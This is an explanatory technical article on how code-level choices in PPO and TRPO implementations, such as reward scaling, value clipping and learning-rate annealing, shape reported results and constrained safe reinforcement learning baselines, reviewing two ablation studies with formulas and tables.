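# How code-level choices in PPO and TRPO affect safe reinforcement learning baselines

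## PPO, TRPO and the constrained methods built on them

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used them to train simulated robots to walk and programs to play video games. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some measure of harm under a limit. The standard methods for doing this extend PPO and TRPO and usually reuse their code.

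PPO and TRPO implementations contain many details that the original papers barely describe, such as how to rescale inputs or set the neural networks' starting weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that such details accounted for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO. Safe methods that extend PPO or TRPO inherit these details, so a published comparison between two safe methods may partly reflect differences in their code.

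### Policies, returns and advantages

At each step, the learner, or agent, receives a description of its surroundings, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory page of its Spinning Up course, distinguishes the state s, a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may leave things out. Papers write their formulas with states, but the program often has only observations. The return is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ typically 0.99.

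A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s. A neural network with parameters θ computes these probabilities, hence the notation π_θ, and training means changing θ so that the expected return J_r rises. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

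A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive if the action does better than the policy's average in that state and negative if it does worse. The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

The true advantages are unknown, so the program estimates them from experience. A second network, the value network, predicts V. After each step, the program computes an error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. This error measures how much better the step went than the network had predicted. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They estimate the advantage Â_t of step t by adding up the errors from that step on, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ × 0.95 per step. Any change in how a program trains the value network therefore also changes the signal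 that trains the policy.

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return fastest. The usual estimate of it is

ĝ = E_t[∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Â_t]

where E_t stands for the average over a batch of recorded steps and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. A step along ĝ makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, and the size of each advantage sets the strength of the push.

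### TRPO and PPO

This estimate holds only close to the policy that collected the data. Small differences in θ can produce large differences in behaviour, and OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains that a single bad step can make performance collapse. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the same batch often lead to destructively large updates.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with this by putting an explicit limit on each update. Let ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t) be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. Each TRPO update addresses the problem

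maximize E_t[ρ_t(θ) Â_t]  subject to  E_t[KL(π_old(·|s_t) ‖ π_θ(·|s_t))] ≤ δ

The expression on the left, the surrogate, approximates the true return. It is accurate to first order near the old policy, but it ignores that a new policy will visit different states. The expression on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The policies within the limit δ form the trust region. In the 2015 experiments, δ was 0.01, so a policy that chose between two actions with probabilities of 50 and 50 percent could move to about 57 and 43 percent in one update, if it moved equally in every state. TRPO approximates the surrogate with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one, uses the conjugate gradient method to find a step, and then does a line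 search along it.

The published TRPO algorithm already departs from the theory behind it. Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that the true return of the new policy is at least its surrogate value minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)² and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. With γ at 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, and a penalty that large allows only tiny steps. The practical algorithm instead sets a hard limit on the average KL divergence. It tends to improve the policy at every update, but the proof no longer guarantees improvement.

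PPO has no explicit limit. It changes the objective instead:

L_clip(θ) = E_t[min(ρ_t(θ) Â_t, clip(ρ_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)]

Here clip(x, a, b) holds x between a and b, and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2, and lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage improves it only until the ratio reaches 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for instance because an action with a positive advantage has become much less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient pulls the ratio back.

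The program maximizes this objective by gradient ascent, usually with Adam, making several passes over the same batch. For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues collected 2,048 steps at a time and made ten passes in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch. They compared objectives on seven robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. The surrogate averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither.

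The full PPO loss has two more terms, a squared error for the value network and an entropy bonus that rewards randomness in the policy to keep the agent exploring. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* weights them by coefficients c₁ and c₂. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents the algorithm with the same loop and three loss terms.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further from the old one, but does not prevent it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states formally that the clipped objective, unlike a KL constraint or a KL penalty, defines no trust region. Engstrom and colleagues explain that every ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step on a new batch, so clipping has no effect on that step. How far the policy then moves depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. OpenAI's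 *Proximal Policy Optimization* says that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and that different PPO programs use different tricks to prevent this. OpenAI's own program stops updating the policy once the average KL divergence passes a threshold, a rule that is not in the clipped objective but affects how large the update is.

### Adding a cost limit

The mathematical model behind both algorithms is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. A constrained MDP adds a cost for each step, separate from the reward, and a cost limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the task as

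maximize J_r(π)  subject to  J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c is the expected total cost. Cost has its own value function and its own advantage, A_c, with the same definitions as for reward. An action with a positive A_c causes more cost than the policy's average in that state.

A person chooses the cost limit d. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so an acceptable policy may act unsafely in up to 2.5 percent of its steps. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with no cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half also meets the limit.

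A designer could also skip the constraint and subtract the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. Achiam and colleagues showed how narrow the range of workable weights can be when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

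Lagrangian methods learn the weight during training. They rest on the function

L(θ, λ) = J_r(π_θ) − λ(J_c(π_θ) − d),  λ ≥ 0

which the policy parameters θ should maximize and the multiplier λ should minimize. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit. A larger λ then makes L smaller, without bound, so no policy that breaks the limit can be a solution. If the cost lies below the limit, the minimizing λ is zero and only the reward remains.

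In practice the program alternates between the two variables. It improves the policy for the current λ and then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

With a step size η of 0.01 and a limit of 25, a measured cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that the convergence theory requires the policy to adapt on a faster timescale than λ. They say the rule's main weakness is that λ reacts late because it accumulates past violations, so cost can swing above and below the limit. One remedy, PID control, adds a term for the current violation and another for the rate at which cost is rising.

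The policy half of the alternation needs almost no new machinery. The product λd does not depend on θ, so the gradient of L is the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient. Each of these has the policy-gradient form given above, and together they amount to a single policy gradient with the combined advantage

A_r − λA_c

If an action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, its combined advantage is +1 when λ is 1, and the update makes the action more likely. Once λ has risen to 2, the combined advantage is −1 and the update makes the action less likely. PPO-Lagrangian uses the combined advantage in PPO's clipped objective, and TRPO-Lagrangian uses it in TRPO's surrogate. PPO and TRPO are the backbones of these methods, meaning the unconstrained algorithms they are built on.

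Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) also builds on TRPO but handles the cost limit d inside each update. It maximizes the reward surrogate within the KL trust region while requiring that the current cost, plus the change the step is expected to cause, not exceed d. To make the problem solvable for a large network, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the step and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. The solution also contains a multiplier, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update. When no step inside the trust region can satisfy the cost condition, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that reduces cost. A line search then tests the proposed step against sampled estimates of the constraints.

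### Where the algorithm ends and the code begins

A codebase is one implementation of an algorithm, together with its default settings. Two codebases can both be called PPO, compute the clipped objective correctly, and still train different policies because they make different code-level choices. These are implementation decisions that change how training runs but are not part of the algorithm as its paper defines it. Engstrom and colleagues call them "code-level optimizations". They distinguish these deliberate changes to the training procedure from choices that are not meant to alter it, such as whether to use the neural network package PyTorch or TensorFlow.

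Suppose two programs have recorded the same four steps, with estimated advantages of 2, 4, 6 and 8. All four can be positive if the value network has set its predictions too low. The first program puts these numbers into the clipped objective as they are. The second normalizes them first, using the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the batch:

Â_norm = (Â − μ) / σ

Here μ is 5 and σ is about 2.24, so the second program uses advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Both programs compute PPO's formula exactly, but the first pushes the probabilities of all four actions up, while the second pushes two of them down. For the first action, the objective stops improving once the probability ratio rises to 1.2 in the first program or falls to 0.8 in the second.

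This operation is advantage normalization. Subtracting the mean can reverse the sign of an advantage, as it does here. Dividing by σ doesn't change any signs, but in PPO it changes the weight of the advantages relative to the entropy bonus. TRPO has no entropy bonus and takes its step size from δ, so the division by itself has almost no effect there.

Engstrom and colleagues do not list advantage normalization among the additions they found in OpenAI's widely used PPO code. Their list has nine others:

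- Value clipping limits how far the value network's prediction may move from its previous prediction in one update.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by a running measure of how much discounted returns vary.
- Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
- Observation normalization shifts and scales each input feature by its running mean and standard deviation.
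- Observation clipping cuts off extreme input values, usually at −10 and 10.
- Orthogonal initialization draws the starting weights as orthogonal matrices, with a different scale for different layers.
- Learning-rate annealing lowers the optimizer's step size over the course of training.
- Hyperbolic tangent activations bound the output of each hidden unit between −1 and 1.
- Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

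Early stopping on KL divergence, the rule in OpenAI's Spinning Up program, belongs in the same family.

The line between algorithm and code is not perfectly sharp. The PPO paper mentions hyperbolic tangent activations, and its table of settings for Atari games anneals both the learning rate and ε to zero. Its settings for the seven robot tasks list a constant learning rate. None of these choices appears in PPO's objective, so a reader who implements PPO from its formulas and pseudocode would miss them. Copying the settings from the appendix would still require deciding which table applies to a new task.

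Constrained methods inherit all of these choices and add some of their own. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, documents two versions of PPO-Lagrangian. In OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, the combined advantage is (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the sum of the two weights at 1 however large λ grows, and PPO's clip then applies to reward and cost together. The sample code in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* also divides by 1 + λ, but it clips only the reward term. If an action has zero reward advantage and a positive cost advantage, and ε is 0.2, the first objective gives no incentive to lower the action's probability below 80 percent of its old value, while the second still does. The tutorial also updates λ after the policy, whereas the OmniSafe source code updates it before.

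A Lagrangian method can also use different units in its multiplier update and its policy update. The multiplier update uses the raw cost of whole episodes, but the policy update multiplies the multiplier λ by cost advantages that the program may have rescaled. The agent is restrained by the effective penalty, which is the weight of cost relative to reward in raw units after all rescaling. Two programs with the same λ can therefore apply different effective penalties.

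## An ablation that separated PPO from its additions

PPO earned more reward than TRPO in published tests, and researchers generally credited its clipped objective. But the PPO program in Baselines, OpenAI's public repository of implementations, contained the nine additions listed above, which the TRPO program lacked. Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that switches off parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Their code release, *implementation matters*, lets users run PPO without the additions and TRPO with them.

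### What the additions compute

Value clipping changes the loss of the value network. In the PPO paper, the network minimizes the squared error (V − V_targ)², where V is its prediction for a state and V_targ is a target computed from the recorded rewards. The Baselines program minimizes this instead:

L_V = max[(V − V_targ)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_targ)²]

Here V_old is the prediction before the update, and ε has the same value as in PPO's policy objective. Suppose V_old is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Training raises the prediction to 10.2. Just above 10.2, the clipped term stays at (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24 and is larger than the unclipped term, so the gradient is zero. If the prediction drops to 9, the unclipped term is larger, and its gradient raises the prediction again.

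A probability ratio has no unit, but a value prediction is in units of reward. An ε of 0.2 slows the value network severely if returns run into the thousands and hardly restrains it if they are around 1. How tight value clipping is therefore depends on another addition, reward scaling. For each step, the program updates a discounted sum of past rewards and divides the new reward by the standard deviation σ of all the values this sum has taken so far:

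R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t,  r′_t = r_t / σ(R)

Dividing by a σ of 20 turns a reward of 2 into 0.1. If σ later grows to 50, the same reward becomes 0.04. Multiplying every raw reward by ten leaves the scaled rewards unchanged, because σ also grows tenfold. The program does not subtract the mean, so a positive reward stays positive. If a constrained method scales reward this way but does not scale cost or normalize its advantages afterwards, its effective penalty drifts during training even when λ is constant.

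*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gives the remaining settings from the Baselines code. Orthogonal initialization uses a scale of √2 for hidden layers, 1 for the value network's last layer and 0.01 for the policy's last layer. The 0.01 scale makes an untrained policy's average action almost the same in every state. On simulated robots, annealing lowers the learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to zero. The code clips rewards after scaling them and observations after normalizing them. Gradient clipping limits the combined norm of the policy's and value network's gradients, so a large error in the value network can also shrink the policy's step.

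The Baselines program also normalizes advantages, separately for each minibatch. The list of nine omits this step, so the ablation does not estimate its effect. The step may have been left out because an earlier paper by the same team, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), includes the normalized advantage in the objectives of both TRPO and PPO, which makes it part of the algorithms rather than an addition to them.

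### Sixteen configurations of PPO

Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of four additions, the most their computing power allowed: value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and learning-rate annealing. They trained each of the 16 configurations on two tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, Humanoid (a human figure in three dimensions) and Walker2d (a two-legged figure that moves in a plane). For each configuration, they tried a grid of learning rates with five random seeds and kept the learning rate with the highest average reward. Without this search, an addition could look harmful just because it needs a different learning rate.

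That left 80 agents per task. For each addition, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the rewards of the 40 agents that had it against those of the 40 that did not. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each shifted the rewards considerably, and agents needed all three to reach the highest rewards in the grid.

That finding does not include value clipping. The ICLR Blog Track article says the ablation provides no evidence that value clipping helps, and that a much larger Google study found it harmful. The plots also pool eight configurations on each side, so they show an addition's average effect but not whether, for example, reward scaling helps only in combination with annealing. They do not cover the other five additions, including observation normalization.

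### The four-way comparison

For the main experiment, Engstrom and colleagues built the two missing combinations. PPO-M, for "minimal", keeps the clipped objective but has an ordinary value loss, unscaled rewards, default initialization, a fixed learning rate and none of the other additions. TRPO+ is TRPO with PPO's additions, plus a schedule that changes the KL limit δ during training, because TRPO's policy update has no learning rate to anneal.

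The team trained at least 80 agents for each estimate and added a third MuJoCo task, the one-legged Hopper. The table gives the average rewards, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | no | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
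| TRPO | no | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points in that comparison, but by only 47 when TRPO has the additions too (TRPO+). On Walker2d, the lead falls from 501 to 242. On Humanoid, PPO leads TRPO by 220 but trails TRPO+ by 224, so which algorithm looks better depends on whether TRPO has the additions. A comparison of PPO-Lagrangian with CPO could be confounded in the same way if the PPO code has additions that CPO's TRPO code lacks.

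Engstrom and colleagues summarized the table with two measures. Their "average algorithmic improvement" (AAI) is the largest effect of changing the algorithm while the additions stay the same:

AAI = max(|PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO|)

Their "average code-level improvement" (ACLI) is the largest effect of changing the additions while the algorithm stays the same:

ACLI = max(|PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO|)

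For Humanoid, the calculation runs:

AAI = max(|806 − 1030|, |674 − 586|) = max(224, 88) = 224

ACLI = max(|806 − 674|, |1030 − 586|) = max(132, 444) = 444

The same arithmetic gives an AAI of 242 and an ACLI of 557 on Walker2d, and an AAI of 99 and an ACLI of 423 on Hopper. The published ACLI for Hopper is 421, perhaps because the team used unrounded rewards. On all three tasks, changing the additions had a larger effect than changing the algorithm.

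Each measure is the larger of two absolute differences, not an average as its name suggests. This hides an exception on Humanoid, where the additions raised PPO's reward by only 132, less than the 224 points between PPO and TRPO+. The usual analysis of a two-by-two experiment would average the signed differences instead. Calculated that way, the additions raised reward by 408 on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid, while switching from TRPO to PPO changed it by +93, +73 and −68. These averages support the same conclusion more clearly. The confidence intervals also support it, since they overlap in three of the six comparisons between algorithms and in none of the six comparisons between code with and without the additions.

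Those intervals reflect variation between random seeds but don't account for how widely Engstrom and colleagues searched for good settings. For TRPO, they searched over the value network's learning rate and the KL limit, among other things. For TRPO+, they also searched over the configuration of additions and the KL schedule. A wider search tends to find a better result even if none of the extra options matters much.

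TRPO and TRPO+ also used different settings on Humanoid. TRPO+ had a KL limit of 0.1 where TRPO had 0.07, and its value network learned at one sixth of the rate. Its GAE (generalized advantage estimation) factor, which weights later errors in the advantage estimate, was 0.85 instead of the customary 0.95. The GAE factor is not one of the nine additions, but it can greatly affect reward. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025), raising it from 0.95 to 1 cut PPO's reward by more than 40 percent on Walker2d and on HalfCheetah, another running task. Some of the 444 points that TRPO+ gained on Humanoid may therefore come from the GAE factor and the looser KL limit. The evidence from Walker2d and Hopper is cleaner because TRPO and TRPO+ both used a GAE factor of 0.95 there.

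PPO may not have had all nine additions. Its settings list a gradient-clipping threshold of −1, which presumably means clipping was off, whereas TRPO+ clipped gradients at 0.5 or 1.

The ablation also tested only three tasks from one simulator, which is narrow evidence. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found three ways standard PPO fails outside the usual MuJoCo and Atari benchmarks, and warned that many design choices suit particular simulated environments. Engstrom and colleagues thank Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO.

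### How the additions change the size of updates

Final reward cannot show whether an algorithm keeps each new policy close to the old one, so Engstrom and colleagues measured this directly. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch. On later steps, it removes an action's gradient once its probability ratio has passed the limit, but it does not pull the ratio back. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) adds that PPO averages gradients over the whole batch, so the policy keeps changing even when some ratios are out of bounds. Because all actions share the same network weights, updates for other actions can push an out-of-bounds ratio even further past the limit.

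On Humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues recorded the largest ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies once every 25 steps. The largest ratio repeatedly exceeded the limit of 1 + ε in both PPO and PPO-M. It also exceeded that limit in TRPO, which does not try to limit ratios. The average KL divergence stayed well below TRPO's limit of 0.07 in all three algorithms, at least with well-tuned settings.

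The KL divergence tended to rise from iteration to iteration in PPO-M, but with the additions it peaked about halfway through training and then fell. The clipped objective cannot explain this difference because both programs maximize it. Learning-rate annealing is the most likely cause, since it makes later steps smaller. *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also found highly inconsistent policy changes in PPO without the additions, and attributed the better behaviour of full PPO mainly to learning-rate decay. In a constrained method, larger policy updates can also change the cost more between measurements, so annealing can affect safety during training as well as reward.

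*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) had already shown that PPO neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a trust region. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) measured the ratios on Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot. They used an annealed learning rate and an ε of 0.1, the value at which PPO performed best. Clipping should have kept the ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. More passes over the same batch pushed them further outside that range, even with the same clipping and annealing.

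### PPO without clipping

If clipping does not keep the new policy close to the old one, PPO might work without it. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with PPO-NoClip, in which they set ε to 10³² so that the clip never takes effect. They searched for the best combination of additions for this version.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-NoClip | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
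| PPO-M | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |

PPO-NoClip had a higher average reward than PPO-M on every task, although their confidence intervals overlap on Walker2d. Of the two, only PPO-M uses clipping, the mechanism that gave PPO its name. PPO-NoClip came close to full PPO on Hopper and matched it on Humanoid. It fell 425 points short on Walker2d, so clipping may still have helped there.

The search gave policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower for PPO-NoClip than for PPO (0.00002 instead of 0.00015 on Humanoid, for example). PPO-NoClip also had its own GAE factor and entropy coefficient on each task. The experiment shows that PPO can do without the clip if other settings keep its steps small, but not that a programmer could delete the clip and leave the other settings unchanged.

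Sun and colleagues replaced the clip with a stopping rule. Their algorithm, Early Stopping Policy Optimization, maximizes the unclipped surrogate over several passes through a batch and stops once the average distance of the ratios from 1, computed after each pass, exceeds a threshold. It earned significantly more reward than PPO across many simulated robot tasks. This result supports the finding about PPO-NoClip and shows that a stopping rule, which many programs treat as a detail, can replace the clipped objective.

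### Later repetitions of the comparison

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* contains an independent version of the four-way comparison on six MuJoCo tasks, with five runs of ten million steps on each task. Its full versions of PPO and TRPO use value clipping, reward and observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and a GAE factor of 0.95, and its full PPO also anneals the learning rate. Its minimal versions lack these additions and use a GAE factor of 1. TRPO had the higher average on all six tasks without the additions and on five of six with them. On Walker2d, TRPO averaged 2454 to PPO's 424 without them and 4473 to 1490 with them. The paper presents these results as support for Engstrom and colleagues, and they do contradict the belief that PPO is simply the better algorithm.

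It doesn't support the claim that the additions matter more than the algorithm. Applying the AAI and ACLI formulas to these rewards gives the algorithm the larger effect on four of the six tasks:

| | AAI | ACLI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1101 | 770 |
| Walker2d | 2983 | 2019 |
| HalfCheetah | 1710 | 2025 |
| Ant | 4623 | 2966 |
| Humanoid | 3885 | 3965 |
| Humanoid Standup | 52624 | 49439 |

These numbers are much noisier than those of Engstrom and colleagues because each estimate uses five runs, and the PPO implementation may also partly explain them. On Ant, its reward climbed to about 1,000 in the first million steps and then collapsed, ending at 59. *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a final reward of 2852 for PPO on the same task, with different code and settings. So a weak implementation can produce an effect that the formulas count as the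 algorithm's.

The trust-region-layers paper also compared the average reward of PPO and a minimal version, PPO-M, after 20 percent of training and at the end, using 40 seeds per task. Unlike the original PPO-M, this version keeps the observation normalization, network architecture and initialization of the standard PPO implementation.

| | PPO at 20% | PPO-M at 20% | PPO at end | PPO-M at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
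| Hopper | 1881 | 1030 | 2515 | 2321 |
| Walker2d | 2490 | 1994 | 3447 | 2771 |
| HalfCheetah | 2048 | 1922 | 2880 | 3272 |
| Ant | 1657 | 1494 | 2852 | 2783 |
| Humanoid | 1723 | 604 | 4969 | 5172 |

Early in training, the remaining additions helped on every task, and on Humanoid they nearly tripled the reward. By the end, PPO-M had overtaken PPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Annealing may explain part of the reversal, since an agent can improve little once its learning rate is close to zero. The measured value of an addition therefore depends on how long training lasts. Engstrom and colleagues reported Humanoid rewards between 586 and 1030, far below the roughly 5,000 that PPO reached here, so their large Humanoid effects probably reflect an early stage of learning.

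Wang and colleagues make the most substantial revision to the explanation of why the additions help. They argue that PPO does well mainly because it trains its value network more. PPO takes 320 gradient steps per batch, and each one also updates the value network. The plain policy gradient takes one policy step per batch and normally updates its value network only once. When they gave the plain policy gradient 50 or more value updates per batch and kept its single policy step, it matched PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid, with five seeds per task.

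In their Hopper runs, PPO with a single pass per batch kept its ratios within the limit but learned less than standard PPO, which exceeded it. This is also evidence against the idea that PPO succeeds by keeping its ratios within bounds. The single pass also gives the value network far fewer updates, and earlier measurements suggest that the value network matters. Ilyas and colleagues found that the value networks of PPO and TRPO agents missed the true values by about 50 percent, and that agents without a value network to provide a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

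This account changes how to interpret the result for reward scaling, one of the three additions that stood out in the sixteen-configuration test. Wang and colleagues found that reward scaling improved the plain policy gradient when the value network got 1 or 10 updates per batch but made no significant difference at 100. Large raw rewards are hard for a barely trained network to predict, and scaling makes them easier to predict. The benefit of reward scaling therefore depends on how much the value network is trained, so a researcher cannot assume it will be the same in another program.

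The number of value-network updates is also a code-level choice, though it is not among the nine additions. TRPO defaults to 5 updates per batch in OpenAI Baselines and 80 in OpenAI's Spinning Up, both with a learning rate of 0.001. Two papers can therefore both report results for TRPO with default settings even though one updated its value network sixteen times as often per batch.

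## A study of 250,000 agents and more than fifty choices

The sixteen-configuration test covered four additions on two tasks. In the same year, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google Research ran a much larger experiment, reported in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They built more than fifty choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents with different combinations of them. On-policy algorithms, which include PPO and TRPO, learn from data that the current policy has just collected. The study later appeared at a conference as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (2021).

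### How the experiment isolates a choice

Among fifty settings picked at random, at least one usually prevents learning. Changing one setting at a time can also mislead, since a minibatch size may look bad only because the learning rate doesn't suit it. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture, advantage estimation, and normalization and clipping, and ran a separate experiment on each. In each experiment, they sampled the group's choices at random and fixed the rest at a base configuration close to the PPO defaults in OpenAI Baselines. The exception was the learning rate, which they varied in every experiment because it interacts with so many other choices.

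In the normalization group, for example, the team randomly chose each configuration's clipping thresholds, its learning rate from four options, and whether to normalize observations, value targets and advantages. They sampled 2,000 configurations for each of five MuJoCo tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and trained three agents per configuration, for a total of 30,000 agents in this group.

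Training lasted one million steps, or two million on Ant and Humanoid. Every 100,000 steps, the program measured the policy's average return over 100 episodes. An agent's score is the average of these measurements, so if two agents reach the same level, the one that learns faster scores higher. A configuration's score is the median of its three agents' scores.

The team judged each choice by comparing the 95th percentile of the scores under each of its values. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices, since the best of 20 has a 64 percent chance of beating the 95th percentile. The team also counted how often each value occurred among the best 5 percent of configurations. If half of all configurations use a value but nearly all of the best ones do, that value probably helps.

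The base configuration collects experience in short segments, which limits how far the results apply to other programs. It runs 256 copies of the simulator at once and collects 2,048 steps per batch, so each copy contributes only 8 consecutive steps. Baselines collects all 2,048 steps from a single copy on MuJoCo tasks. In the base configuration, every advantage estimate relies on the value network's prediction after at most 8 steps, so choices that affect the value network may matter more than usual. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rewards fell sharply on some tasks as the number of copies rose, which they attribute to the short segments.

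### Results beside the earlier ablation

The table sets the results for the choices most relevant to safe reinforcement learning beside those of the ablation.

| Choice | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normalization | no separate test | crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Reward scaling or value normalization | large gain from reward scaling | value normalization crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |
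| Advantage normalization | no test | little effect |
| Value clipping | no evidence of a benefit | harmful at every threshold |
| Learning-rate annealing | large gain | 15 percent on Ant, very small gains on three tasks |
| Initialization | large gain from the whole scheme | 66 percent on Humanoid from the scale of the policy's last layer |
| Initial action noise | no test | standard deviation of 0.5 best on every task except Hopper |

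Value normalization resembles reward scaling but acts in a different place. The program keeps a running mean μ_V and standard deviation σ_V of the value targets and trains the network to output

V_out = (V_targ − μ_V) / σ_V

If the targets have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200, a target of 700 becomes 1. Before computing advantages, the program converts the output back to μ_V + σ_V V_out, so the advantages stay in raw units of reward. Reward scaling, by contrast, shrinks the rewards and therefore the advantages.

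The two studies disagree about Walker2d, where reward scaling helped and value normalization hurt. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they switched value clipping off for this experiment. When raw rewards are large, reward scaling loosens the value clip, so some of its benefit could come from undoing the harm caused by value clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues also suspect that value normalization works by changing how fast the value network fits its targets. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' later finding that reward scaling stops mattering once the value network gets enough updates.

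The harm from value normalization on Walker2d also weakens other results for that task, because the base configuration kept it on. The 95th percentile on Walker2d was 1,564 in the normalization group but between 565 and 810 in the groups for policy losses, architecture, time steps and optimizers, so those four experiments compared choices in agents that had learned comparatively little.

Adam may partly explain why advantage normalization had so little effect. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant change in the scale of the advantages. The base configuration also had no entropy bonus, so rescaling the advantages could not change the weight of a bonus relative to them. A Lagrangian method, however, uses one advantage for reward and another for cost, and normalizing them separately changes their relative scale, which Adam cannot undo.

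The evidence against value clipping is strong. The team tried thresholds of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and agents did best with no clipping. The thresholds span a factor of a thousand, so a poor choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the result. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the ablation by Engstrom and colleagues, but that ablation only failed to find a benefit, whereas here clipping hurt performance. The Huber loss, which limits the influence of large prediction errors, also did worse than the ordinary squared error on every task. Both techniques weaken the value network's response when its predictions are far off, which happens often early in training.

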